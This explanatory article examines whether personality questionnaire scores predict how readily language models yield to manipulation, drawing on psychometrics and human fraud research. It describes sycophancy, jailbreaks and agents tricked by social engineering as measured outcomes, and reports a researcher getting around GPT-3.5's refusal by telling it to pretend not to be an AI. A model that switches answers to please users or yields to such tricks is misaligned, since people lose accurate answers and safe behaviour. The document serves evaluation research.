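# Do personality test scores of language models predict how easily they are manipulated?

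## What would it mean for a personality test to predict how easily a model is manipulated?

Since the early 2020s, researchers have been giving personality questionnaires written for people to large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most of these questionnaires measure the Big Five personality traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The model rates how well each of a series of short statements describes it, and the researcher averages the ratings into a score for each trait. Some researchers hope that these scores could predict how a model will behave, including how readily it gives in when someone pressures, argues with or deceives it.

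A personality test that predicted how easily a model is manipulated would be useful mainly because it takes less work than testing behaviour directly. One common questionnaire has 44 statements, so thirty complete repetitions produce 1,320 single-digit replies, which a short script can score. Direct tests of behaviour need long conversations and someone to judge them. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats questionnaires as a possible easier substitute. A developer could rerun one after every update without having to coax the model into producing dangerous material. A score that captured a general readiness to yield might also predict how a model responds to attacks nobody has tried yet, which a test built from known attacks does not cover. But if the scores do not predict behaviour, auditors who use questionnaires in place of behavioural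 tests may issue misleading safety certifications, as Kocielnik and colleagues warn.

### The Big Five and the questionnaires

*Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* (John, Naumann and Soto, 2008) traces the Big Five personality traits to the idea that everyday language has words for the differences between people that matter socially. In 1936, Allport and Odbert collected almost 18,000 such words from an unabridged English dictionary. Cattell later took 4,500 trait words from their list and reduced them to 35 variables, largely because the calculations were not feasible with more in the 1940s. Other psychologists had people rate themselves or their acquaintances on such words, then used factor analysis to find groups of ratings that rise and fall together. In 1961, Tupes and Christal found the same five groups across eight samples. Goldberg found them again in 1990 using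 1,710 adjectives, which removed the worry that Cattell's short list had produced them.

Extraverted people are talkative, assertive and energetic. Agreeable people are good-natured, cooperative and trustful, which is why agreeableness comes up so often in discussions of manipulation. Conscientiousness covers being orderly and dependable, neuroticism covers being tense and moody, and openness covers curiosity and imagination. Goldberg called these dimensions "big" because each one sums up many narrower characteristics. All five describe how people differ from one another, and language models may not differ in the same ways.

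Two personality questionnaires, or inventories, dominate the research on models. The Big Five Inventory, or BFI-44, has 44 phrases that complete the sentence "I see myself as someone who...", such as "is talkative" or "worries a lot". In the copy in *Self Report Measures for Love and Compassion Research*, eight phrases measure extraversion, nine agreeableness, nine conscientiousness, eight neuroticism and ten openness. The IPIP-NEO, a free counterpart to a commercial inventory, has 300 statements in its full form. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave both to 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. *FATE-5* (2026) lists a shorter, 120-statement IPIP-NEO and an inventory of only ten items.

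### Running and scoring a test

A person usually sees the whole questionnaire at once. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public collection of such statements, therefore advises researchers to scatter the statements for each trait through the form, so that respondents pay attention to each one instead of ticking the same box all the way down. With models, researchers often put each statement in a separate prompt, so that no answer can affect the next.

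In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave each model one statement from the test at a time and told it to reply with only a single number from 1 ("disagree strongly") to 5 ("agree strongly"). They repeated each statement 27 times per model, with three runs for every combination of three system prompts (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation) and three temperatures (a setting that controls how random the word choice is). The system prompts were bland. One was empty, and another described the model only as a helpful assistant. Researchers call the result a default score, meaning the score a model gets when nobody has told it to play a character.

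Serapio-García and colleagues instead read the probability that the model assigned to each possible rating, without having it write a reply, and took the most likely rating as its answer. The choice between sampling replies and reading probabilities may matter little. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, could do both for seven models, and the averages from repeated sampling almost perfectly matched those computed from the probabilities.

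A trait score is the average of a model's ratings on the statements about that trait. Inventories phrase some statements so that agreement counts against the trait, and the scorer has to reverse those ratings before averaging. Under IPIP's rule, the reversed rating is 6 minus the original, so a 5 becomes a 1 and a 3 stays the same. For example, suppose a model rates two statements about agreeableness, "sympathises with others" and "is not interested in others' problems", at 4 each. The second statement counts against agreeableness, so its rating becomes 6 − 4 = 2. The average is (4 + 2) / 2 = 3, the middle of the scale, although the model agreed with both statements.

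That middling score could reflect a moderate character or just a habit of agreeing with every statement. Flipped items cancel this habit only when they make up half of a scale, and only 16 of the 44 items in the BFI-44 are flipped. A respondent that answered 4 to every item would score 3.1 on agreeableness, where four of the nine items are flipped, and 3.6 on openness, where two of the ten are.

### Reliability, validity and correlation

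Psychologists judge a test by several standards, and a test can meet one while failing another.

*Reliability* is how far a test gives the same result when someone repeats it, or changes its form in ways that should not matter. Part of it is agreement among the items of a single scale. The usual index is Cronbach's alpha, which for a scale of k items is

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

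Alpha approaches 1 when the items rise and fall together from one respondent to the next, because the total then varies far more than the items do separately. It is near 0 when the items are unrelated.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the trait it is named after. Nobody can observe a trait such as extraversion directly, so researchers check whether test scores correlate with other measures as expected. Serapio-García and colleagues checked that a model's extraversion score on the IPIP-NEO correlated with its extraversion score on the BFI, and that it correlated clearly less with its scores on the BFI's other four traits.

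*Predictive validity* is how strongly a test score correlates with separately measured behaviour. A personality test needs it to predict how easily a model is manipulated. Serapio-García and colleagues also report what they call criterion validity, which can be mistaken for predictive validity. Their criteria were 11 other psychometric tests, so the figure measures how one set of questionnaire answers relates to another.

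Studies normally report the link as a *correlation*, written r, a number from −1 to 1 for how closely two measurements rise and fall together. At 1 the points lie on a rising straight line, at −1 on a falling one, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measurement that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. Kocielnik and colleagues give an r of 0.20 as about the most that a broad trait achieves for a specific behaviour in people, which accounts for 4 per cent of the variation. The fewer models a study compares, the larger r must be to pass the customary 5 per cent test of statistical significance. A study needs an r of about 0.60 with 11 models and about 0.40 with 25.

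Contreras's experiment shows that a personality test can be highly reliable and still fail to predict behaviour. It replaced the human inventories with 300 new items about things that language models do, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five scales with alphas of at least 0.93, none of which reliably matched a Big Five trait. The models also answered ordinary user prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of those answers for the same five qualities. The average correlation between the models' descriptions of themselves and the human ratings was 0.09, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. For caution, which the raters scored most consistently, it was −0.14. None of the prompts tried to manipulate the models, so the experiment did not test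 whether the scores predict susceptibility to manipulation.

### Four things that "manipulated" can mean

Susceptibility is how often a model gives in to manipulation. Studies measure at least four outcomes, so a susceptibility rate means little unless we know which of them the study counted.

One is **agreeing with a user's opinion**, or sycophancy. Han and colleagues measured it with moral dilemmas that have no agreed answer. The model answered yes or no, then saw the same dilemma again with a user who favoured the opposite answer. The researchers counted how often it switched. Since neither answer was wrong, a switch is deference rather than a mistake.

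**Being argued into a false belief** does involve a mistake. The tester begins with factual questions that the model gets right, argues for a wrong answer, and asks again. The count is the share of initially correct answers that turn wrong. Questions that the model got wrong at the start have to stay out of the calculation, or an ignorant model will look like a gullible one. ("Belief" is shorthand for the answer the model gives.)

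A model can also **give a harmful answer**, such as instructions for a crime. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and an input that gets a model to answer anyway is called a jailbreak. Researchers measure this with the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests or conversations in which the model gives an unsafe answer, as judged by a person or another model.

Finally, a model working as an agent, with access to email, files or payments, may **fall for a trick**. Security specialists call this social engineering, as they do when the victim is a person. Testers measure the share of runs in which the agent does what the deceiver wanted, such as handing over a confidential record. They also need to record whether the agent finished its legitimate task, because an agent that does nothing can't be tricked.

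There is no strong reason to expect these four rates to rise and fall together. A model that refuses almost everything will have a low attack success rate but may still drop its view of a moral dilemma as soon as a user objects. A single trait could even raise one of the rates and lower another. An agreeable character is trusting, which ought to make it easier to deceive, but also considerate, which ought to make it less willing to help with a crime. A finding that agreeableness "predicts manipulation" would therefore be hard to interpret without knowing which manipulation test was used.

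### Three comparisons

A correlation also needs a set of things to compare, and studies of models use three different sets.

The *between-model* comparison tests whether models with higher default scores give in more than models with lower ones. Someone choosing which model to buy needs this comparison. Contreras's comparison of 25 models is an example.

The *between-settings* comparison uses one model and varies incidental settings, such as the temperature or a bland system prompt. It would help a team that wanted to know whether drift in a model's score predicts drift in its behaviour. Much of the variation in scores may be noise. When Kocielnik and colleagues ran the same combinations of settings in two separate conversations, the two sets of openness scores correlated at 0.01.

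The *between-persona* comparison also tests one model, but with instructions to play different characters. A persona can be as short as a sentence saying that the model is agreeable, supportive and compassionate. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, for example, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) use Big Five traits to shape a model's personality and then run capability and safety benchmarks. The result of such a comparison matters to a company deciding what character to give its assistant.

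Serapio-García and colleagues tested 18 models, but their correlations describe the effects of slight changes in persona within a single model, not differences between models. The variation in their validity analysis came from 50 short biographies that they placed in the prompt (one line reads "I like to remodel homes"), and they calculated the statistics for each model separately.

An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose three models each take an agreeableness test and a sycophancy test, once as a cold character, once with no persona and once as a warm character. Each cell gives the agreeableness score, then the share of answers the model switches to please the user.

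| | Cold persona | No persona | Warm persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.0, 0% | 4.0, 20% | 5.0, 30% |
| Model B | 2.0, 25% | 3.5, 40% | 5.0, 55% |
| Model C | 2.0, 50% | 3.0, 60% | 5.0, 80% |

Within each model (along the rows), a higher agreeableness score goes with more switching, and the correlation is exactly 1. Across the models' default scores (down the middle column), the correlation is −1. Model A is the most agreeable and switches least, while model C is the least agreeable and switches most. A buyer who relied on the rows would pick model C for its low score and get the model that switches most.

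The rows do not imply the opposite conclusion either. Adding 40 percentage points to each of A's rates and subtracting 40 from each of C's leaves every correlation along a row unchanged, because adding a constant does not change a correlation, but it moves the correlation down the middle column from −1 to 1. Comparing personas measures only how a persona changes a model's rate, not the rate the model starts from. Pooling all nine cells of the original table gives an r of about 0.45, which doesn't describe the correlation within any one model or between models.

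Real data can show a similar split between results within one model and results across models. Kocielnik and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on four tasks, and paired each task with two Big Five traits. None of the eight pairings showed a link across the settings of a single model. The standardised slopes, which can be read much like correlations, were all 0.05 or smaller in size. Some slopes between the models' averages were large. Models with higher neuroticism scores took fewer risks in a card game, with a slope of 0.63, as research on people would suggest. But models with higher openness scores showed more stereotyped word associations, with a slope of 0.96, which is the opposite of what research on people suggests. Both slopes are based on only 11 models, so neither is reliable enough to use for choosing a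 model.

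## How well does personality predict who gets manipulated among people?

Among people, Big Five scores only weakly predict who will be tricked, and studies disagree about which traits matter and whether they raise or lower the risk. Results for models should be compared with these human results. A correlation of 0.15 between a model's score and its behaviour would look weak if the correlations in people reached 0.60, but ordinary if they rarely exceeded 0.20.

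### Phishing and fraud

The most realistic evidence comes from field experiments in which researchers send people fake phishing emails without telling them about the test. The emails ask the reader to click a link or hand over a password. *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility*, by Sommestad and Karlzén, covers 48 papers on such experiments. On average, 21 per cent of recipients fell for the email. Of the 140 statistical tests of possible explanations, 116 examined characteristics of the recipient, and 67 of those 116 found nothing significant. Most tests of Big Five traits, including agreeableness, found nothing significant, and neither did most tests of a general readiness to trust others.

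The choice of scam made a much larger difference than any personality trait. When experimenters tried two scams on the same population, the more effective one caught 5.9 times as many people on average. That ratio is somewhat inflated, since Sommestad and Karlzén always divided the higher rate by the lower. In one experiment, a credit card scam caught 0.3 per cent of its targets, while a scam about course registration caught 37 per cent.

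Sommestad and Karlzén counted significant results instead of averaging correlations, because the papers reported effects in too many different ways. Such a count could miss a weak correlation. The median experiment had 248 participants, and with that number a true correlation of 0.10 would reach significance only about a third of the time.

Studies that did find a link contradict one another. Alseadoon and colleagues found that agreeable, open and extraverted people were easier to phish, but Pattinson and colleagues found that extraverted and open people handled phishing emails better than others. Halevi and colleagues found in one study that only neuroticism mattered (reported in Albladi and Weir, 2017, *Personality traits and cyber attack victimisation*), and in another that conscientiousness was the only trait that went with greater susceptibility (reported in *It's the deceiver and the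 receiver*). *Human Cognition through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* (2020) reviews this research and calls it inconclusive. *Profiling User Vulnerability to Phishing Through Psychological and Behavioral Factors* (2026) concludes more firmly that extraversion, openness and neuroticism raise the risk, but only for certain scams, such as those that promise a reward.

Surveys of fraud victims are larger, though they rely on what people remember and admit. *Financial Fraud Victimization Among Young Adults in Taiwan* (Yeh, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,764 people aged 18 to 25. Of these, 839 had lost money to fraud in the past five years, 475 had encountered fraud without losing money, and 450 reported no contact with fraud. Those who had lost money were more neurotic and less extraverted, agreeable, conscientious and open than those who reported no contact. The two groups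 differed by 0.13 to 0.33 standard deviations on these traits, and by 0.63 on self-reported trouble with working memory.

People who never encountered a fraud had no chance to resist one, so a fairer test of susceptibility compares people who lost money to a fraud with people who encountered one and kept their money. Conscientiousness was the only one of the five traits that reliably distinguished these two groups. It is unclear whether that difference existed before the fraud, because losing money may change how people describe themselves.

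Of the five traits, conscientiousness has the best record of predicting who resists manipulation. *The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization* found that older adults who had been victims of fraud were less conscientious, and *Investment scam vulnerability among university students* linked the trait to lower vulnerability among 421 students. *A review of organization-oriented phishing research* also links it to resisting phishing. But *Persoonlijkheidskenmerken van e-fraudeslachtoffers* (Borwell and Jansen) found that 224 Dutch victims of online fraud were more conscientious, more extraverted and less neurotic than the Dutch population. All three differences are the opposite of those found in Taiwan. Victims who complete a survey may be unusually conscientious, which could explain part of the reversal.

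*Big Five personality traits of cybercrime victims* (Van de Weijer and Leukfeldt, 2017) used a representative sample of 3,648 Dutch people, which avoids some of that problem. The Big Five traits were associated with being a victim of crime in general and had little specific connection with cybercrime. However, people who scored higher on openness had higher odds of suffering crimes such as online consumer fraud.

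The disagreements may arise partly because a single trait can both raise and lower susceptibility. Albladi and Weir showed four Facebook posts containing attacks to 316 people recruited through two Saudi universities, and asked them whether they would click or register. They modelled personality as acting through four factors: competence with online threats, trust in the network and its members, motivation to use it, and past experience of cybercrime. More neurotic people were less trusting, which lowered their susceptibility by 0.080 standard deviations for each standard deviation of neuroticism. They were also less competent, which raised it by 0.029. The net effect was −0.051, but it could be positive in a population with a different balance of trust and competence.

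All five net effects were smaller than 0.06. Agreeableness slightly lowered susceptibility, although Albladi and Weir had predicted the opposite. Trust in the network, which is much narrower than a personality trait, had an effect of 0.36.

### Why broad traits predict single acts weakly

The psychologist Walter Mischel argued in 1968 that weak results like these are normal. Correlations between personality questionnaires and what people did in a particular situation seldom rose above about 0.20 to 0.30, and he concluded that behaviour depends far more on the situation than trait theories assumed. In phishing, for example, a coincidence can matter more than how suspicious a person usually is. In one study that Sommestad and Karlzén describe, the email claimed that the recipient had missed a call, and people who really had missed a call found it more believable.

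Seymour Epstein and others replied that one act is a poor measure of how a person behaves, just as one question is a poor exam. When researchers average many acts, the accidents tend to cancel and whatever the acts have in common remains. Suppose a trait correlates at r with each single act, and any two acts correlate with each other at c. The trait's correlation with the average of n acts is then

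r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)c).

If a personality score correlates at r = 0.20 with a single act, and the acts correlate at c = 0.10 with each other, the score correlates at 0.46 with the average of ten acts and 0.58 with the average of fifty. The correlation can never exceed r/√c, which is 0.63 here. Averaging helps less when the acts agree closely, because there is little noise to remove. With c = 0.50, averaging fifty acts gives a correlation of only 0.28.

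Both sides can therefore be right. A trait may barely predict whether someone clicks on a particular email but still help predict how many such emails they click on in a year. This also affects how to judge correlations for models. A model's susceptibility rate based on hundreds of prompts is already an average, so a correlation of 0.20 with it is less impressive than the same correlation with a single act.

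Averaging over many emails has not yet made the Big Five traits good predictors of who falls for phishing. *It's the deceiver and the receiver* suggests that results conflict partly because many studies used only one phishing email. Pattinson and colleagues used 50 emails, and the correlations between traits and susceptibility still lay between −0.11 and 0.18. But the study had only 58 participants, so an observed correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.08 to 0.42. The participants also knew that the task was about phishing, which may have put all of them on guard.

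### Asking about the act itself

Prediction also improves when researchers ask narrower questions. The theory of planned behaviour, which Icek Ajzen developed in the 1980s, holds that the best predictor of an act is the person's intention to do that specific thing. That intention depends on whether the person believes the act would be good or bad, whether they believe people who matter to them would approve, and whether they feel able to do it. The question has to match the behaviour closely, so a researcher who wants to predict whether people will go running this week should ask about running this week rather than about their attitude to health or how conscientious they are.

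Intentions measured in this way correlate with behaviour at about 0.47 on average, which accounts for 22 per cent of the variation in behaviour. A broad trait with a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4 per cent. Researchers have since adapted the theory to language models.

The theory is hard to apply to manipulation, because nobody intends to be deceived. A questionnaire can ask whether someone would click a particular link, as Albladi and Weir did, but people answering it have time to think and may suspect that the link is a trap. Sommestad and Karlzén found three tests of whether performance on written scenarios correlated with falling for real phishing emails, and only one showed a relationship. The figure of 0.47 is probably too high for deception, because it comes from research on many kinds of behaviour, most of which people knowingly choose.

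### A questionnaire made for the purpose

The Susceptibility to Persuasion scale, or StP-II, measures tendencies that fraudsters and advertisers exploit, rather than broad personality. Modic, Anderson and Palomäki (2018), in *We will make you like our research*, assembled it from nine existing questionnaires, which they tested on 779 online workers. The final version has 54 items in ten subscales, including self-control, sensation seeking, attitudes to advertising, and need for cognition, which is the inclination to think hard.

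Modic and colleagues then gave the scale to 6,609 people who had responded to a notice on the BBC Future website. They also recalled how believable they had first found various frauds, such as a flat at half the usual rent or an email about a lottery win. The correlation between the total score and average believability was 0.25. That is only slightly higher than would be expected for a broad trait, even though both measures came from the same questionnaire.

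One subscale, social influence, comes close to measuring how people respond to group pressure, though the survey did not put anyone under pressure from an actual group. Each extra point on the subscale went with 1.37 times the odds of finding at least one of the frauds convincing. The subscale did not reliably predict who lost money once the analysis accounted for who had believed and answered the fraudsters.

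Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested the scale harder by observing whether people changed their minds. In three experiments, American undergraduates answered questions about science, logic and probability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 then argued for an answer the researchers had assigned it, which was sometimes false, and the students answered again. They completed StP-II at the end.

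Within each experiment, scores on the scale were only weakly and inconsistently related to who was persuaded. When Jones and colleagues pooled all three experiments, a score one standard deviation higher went with a 3.9 percentage point higher chance of being persuaded. The result for changes in confidence is equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.1. Need for cognition accounted for most of the link, as people who liked thinking hard were harder to persuade. Students who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were no harder to persuade than other students.

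As with phishing, circumstances had a much larger effect than the person's score. In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The assistant persuaded 95 per cent of them in the fifth conversation when it had been right in all four earlier ones, and 61 per cent when it had been wrong in all four.

### What a correlation buys

Correlations are hard to picture, but a simple formula turns them into a hit rate. Suppose that test scores and susceptibility both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Among people who score above the median on the test, the share who are also above the median in susceptibility is

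1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

with the arcsine in radians. The formula comes from geometry. After suitable rescaling, each person is a point on a plane that is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The people who are above both medians fill a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r), out of a full circle of 2π. Dividing the wedge's share of the circle by one half, the proportion of people who score high on the test, gives the hit rate. A useless test scores 50 per cent.

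| Correlation | Hit rate | Approximate human example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 52% | Extraversion, comparing fraud victims with people who had no contact with fraud (Yeh and colleagues) |
| 0.20 | 56% | A broad trait and a single act |
| 0.25 | 58% | StP-II and finding frauds believable (Modic and colleagues) |
| 0.47 | 66% | Intention and the matching behaviour |
| 0.87 | 84% | None of the studies above |

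The examples are approximate, since outcomes such as losing money are yes-or-no events and don't follow a bell curve. Suppose an employer has 200 staff and can afford anti-phishing training for 100 of them. If personality scores correlate with susceptibility at 0.20, training the 100 people with the riskiest scores would reach about 56 of the 100 most susceptible, compared with about 50 if the employer chose at random.

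## Does a model get the same score when it is tested again?

Recent models usually get nearly the same score when someone repeats a test word for word. The score can move much further when the tester changes something that should not matter, such as the format of the answer options. These shifts limit what a score can predict, because noise hides real relationships. If a personality score and a measure of susceptibility have reliabilities of ρ₁ and ρ₂, where 1 means no noise, a true correlation R appears in the data as about

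r = R√(ρ₁ρ₂).

A true correlation of 0.40 would shrink to 0.20 if both reliabilities were 0.50.

Psychologists often retest people after some weeks, so the result also reflects changes in mood and circumstances. A model doesn't change in this way between two runs. As *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) points out about simulated respondents, repeating an unchanged test measures only the randomness in how the model picks its answers. At temperature zero, where the model always outputs the most probable word, even that randomness nearly disappears. A high retest correlation therefore means less for a model than for a person, because it is easier to get.

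The date of testing matters for models that a company hosts, because the company can update them without changing their names. For *Assessing the nature of large language models*, Speed (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a set of personality and cognitive tests on four dates between 1 June and 10 July 2023. The answers varied a good deal, though Speed calculated no reliability coefficient. To get answers to the personality tests, Speed had to ask the model to pretend that it was not an AI. By 28 July it had begun to refuse, and Speed abandoned a repeat of one long questionnaire partway through.

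### Format and wording

Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, borrowed three prompts from three earlier studies, each of which had used only its own. One prompt offered lettered options from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate". Another numbered the options from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The last listed no options and asked for a number from 1 to 5. Gupta and colleagues put the 300 IPIP statements to ChatGPT and three Llama 2 chat models in each format, with the temperature close to zero. These were the openness scores:

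| | Lettered options | Numbered options | Number only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.48 | 3.32 | 2.57 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.29 | 3.11 | 3.90 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.00 | 2.11 | 4.43 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.55 | 2.85 | 3.07 |

ChatGPT has the highest openness score of the four models in the first column and the lowest in the last. Anyone who correlated openness with susceptibility across these models could reach opposite conclusions depending on the format.

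Reversing the options or the direction of the scale also changed the scores. In the number-only format, ChatGPT's openness rose from 2.57 to 3.60 when 5 rather than 1 meant "agree". For each of the five traits, its two scores lie at similar distances on either side of the midpoint of 3, as they would if the model gave much the same digits whichever way the scale ran. Gupta and colleagues found statistically significant differences in 29 of their 30 comparisons between formats for ChatGPT, compared with 19 to 26 for the Llama 2 models. The research on people that they cite found no such effect of option order.

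A score can even flip when the meaning of the answer stays the same. *LMLPA* (2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo had to say how often it writes text that could seem disrespectful. It replied that it never does, but when the options were in reverse order, it replied that it always strives to be respectful. A scorer who looked only for the words "never" and "always" would put these answers at opposite ends of the scale.

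Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, tested even smaller changes. They turned 39 psychological questionnaires into 693 yes-or-no questions for 17 models, then altered a space, a line break or one word of the prompt. GPT-4 kept between 88 and 95 per cent of its answers, depending on the change. Some small models were far less consistent, and Falcon-7B gave no valid answers when the prompt had a space after a colon.

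The models were less consistent when a statement was negated. Someone who agrees with "I talk a lot" should disagree with "I don't talk a lot", but 10 of the 15 models reversed their answers only about half the time or less, which is no better than guessing. This check matters because a model that answers yes to everything would look perfectly stable when the options change order. Only GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL were at least 60 per cent consistent on all four checks, which covered the order of the options, their labels and two kinds of negation.

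### The PERSIST study

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, AAAI 2026) collected more than two million answers for a project called PERSIST. It used the BFI-44 and the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item questionnaire about manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness. Most of the experiments covered 23 models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Six other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, were used only in the reasoning tests.

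In the basic experiment, each model answered the questions one at a time in a single conversation, with its earlier answers still visible. Tosato and colleagues repeated this with 250 random orders of the questions. They set the temperature to zero, which removed almost all randomness from the choice of words. Even for models with more than 400 billion parameters, the ratings of each question varied across orders with a standard deviation of more than 0.3 points on the five-point scale.

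If a model rates an item 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the other, its ratings of that item have a standard deviation of 0.3. The effect on a trait score depends on whether the ratings of different items vary together. If the ratings of the nine agreeableness items vary independently, their average has a standard deviation of 0.3/√9 = 0.1. If a particular item order shifts all nine ratings the same way, the standard deviation of the average stays at 0.3, which could easily change the ranking of models whose scores are a few tenths apart.

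Question order affects scores only because the model's earlier answers remain in the conversation. Putting each statement in a fresh conversation, as Han and colleagues did, removes this source of instability, but wording can still affect the scores.

Tosato and colleagues tested the effect of conversation history by asking 100 model-assisted paraphrases of each question, with and without the earlier exchanges. Including the history made answers more variable in the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters and less variable in the four larger ones. Paraphrasing made the larger models' answers more variable than reordering the questions alone did, but had no significant effect on the smaller models.

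Larger models varied less overall. As Tosato and colleagues acknowledge, this may be partly because they gave more extreme ratings, and a rating close to 5 has little room to vary. Rewriting the items to suit a language model, for instance by replacing "is depressed, blue" with "focuses on negative aspects", left the variation about the same.

Reasoning in writing before answering generally made the ratings of the Qwen 3, DeepSeek and Claude models more variable, and in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models the variation grew with the amount of reasoning. At the same time, the GPT-OSS and Qwen 3 models generally showed more certainty in each individual rating. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model produces a different justification in each run, and that each justification leads to its own rating. The reasoning tests also ran at a temperature of 0.6, because reasoning models work poorly at zero. At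 0.6, words are chosen partly at random, so a long chain of reasoning gave chance more opportunities to change the rating.

### Retests of newer models

In 2026 tests, newer models' scores were highly reliable when the questions stayed the same. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave seven questionnaires to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model took them five times in English and five times in Chinese, with every item in a separate request. The repeats agreed closely for most models. A program trained on the other runs correctly identified which model had produced a new set of answers 81 to 83 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing.

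Changing the language moved the scores more than repeating the test did. In Chinese, the models' answers were on average more extraverted, but less agreeable, less open and less emotionally stable. The language also affected which questions the models would answer. After five attempts at each question, they still left 17 per cent unanswered in English and 9 per cent in Chinese. Kimi-K2 left 34 per cent unanswered in English and 6 per cent in Chinese. A trait score averages only the questions a model answered, so the same model's English and Chinese scores can be based on different questions.

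Shao and colleagues ran their main test in April 2026 and tested again in June with a reworded prompt. The scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini changed relatively little, while those of some other models changed more. The models may have been updated between the two tests, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the new wording.

Temperature seems to have little effect on scores from some Big Five questionnaires. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models eleven questionnaires in Russian, three times at each of four temperature settings. Scores on the BFI-2, a newer version of the Big Five Inventory, were very stable. Scores for anxiety and depression varied much more, as did scores for extraversion and neuroticism on an older test, the Eysenck Personality Inventory. A stable score on one questionnaire therefore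 does not guarantee a stable score on another that measures a trait of the same name. However, Fedorinina and colleagues measured variation by dividing the standard deviation by the average score, which can exaggerate variation when the average is close to zero.

Models also differ in how consistently they answer when they play characters. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), 31 models each answered surveys 20 times as the same 30 invented people. The paper measured reliability by the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between respondents, not between repeats. This correlation ranged from 0.52 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.93 for four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Twenty-three models matched or beat a published figure of 0.78 for people. GPT-5.4-mini reached only 0.67, although it had been one of the steadiest models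 in the default test by Shao and colleagues. The two studies used different questionnaires, so playing a character may not be the only reason for the difference.

Kocielnik and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.01 between repeated openness scores, which is compatible with the high reliability in these studies. They compared settings of a single model, which barely differ, so noise made up most of the variation. Suppose the noise in a score has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true scores of different models have a standard deviation of 0.4, the reliability is 0.4²/(0.4² + 0.1²), or 0.94. If the true scores for different settings of one model have a standard deviation of only 0.03, it is 0.08. A questionnaire can therefore reliably tell models apart even when it is useless for tracking small changes within one model.

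### What Cronbach's alpha misses

Researchers often support a model's personality scores with a high Cronbach's alpha, the index of agreement among the items of one scale. When the items have similar variances, alpha is roughly

α = kc / (1 + (k − 1)c),

where k is the number of items and c is the average correlation between two of them. Ten items that correlate at 0.57 give an alpha of 0.93. A longer scale needs less agreement, and forty items that correlate at only 0.20 still give 0.91.

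A high alpha rules out random answering. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), random answers produced alphas around zero, while a population of characters played by GPT-4 reached 1.00 for extraversion.

But alpha compares items with one another under a single prompt, so it cannot detect a new prompt that moves them all together. Suppose three models rate two items about sociability. Model A gives 2 and 2, model B gives 3 and 3, and model C gives 4 and 4. Each item has a variance of 1, and the totals of 4, 6 and 8 have a variance of 4. The full formula gives

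α = 2/(2 − 1) × (1 − 2/4) = 1.

Now suppose that after a change of wording, model A gives 4 and 4, model B still gives 3 and 3, and model C gives 2 and 2. Alpha is again 1, although the least sociable model has become the most sociable. Shu and colleagues also distinguish alpha, which measures agreement between different questions, from their own tests, which measured agreement between two versions of one question.

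The scales in Contreras's experiment also gave stable scores across runs, with correlations of at least 0.965, and had high alphas. But Contreras also wrote a second set of items, each of which described a situation and offered four possible responses. The situation items and the ordinary rating items ranked the 25 models in unrelated orders even when they were meant to measure the same quality, with an average correlation of −0.07. Each quality had 20 rating items but only five situation items, so noise in the shorter set probably lowered that correlation.

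Alpha also depends on who the respondents are. Serapio-García and colleagues used one model and gave it a different biography for each respondent. Gupta and colleagues compare this to asking one person to take a test repeatedly while pretending to be different people, and then calling the test reliable. An alpha calculated this way does not show that the default scores of different models are reliable.

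### What averaging can repair

Averaging several runs removes much of the noise. If a single run has a reliability of ρ, the average of n runs has a reliability of

nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

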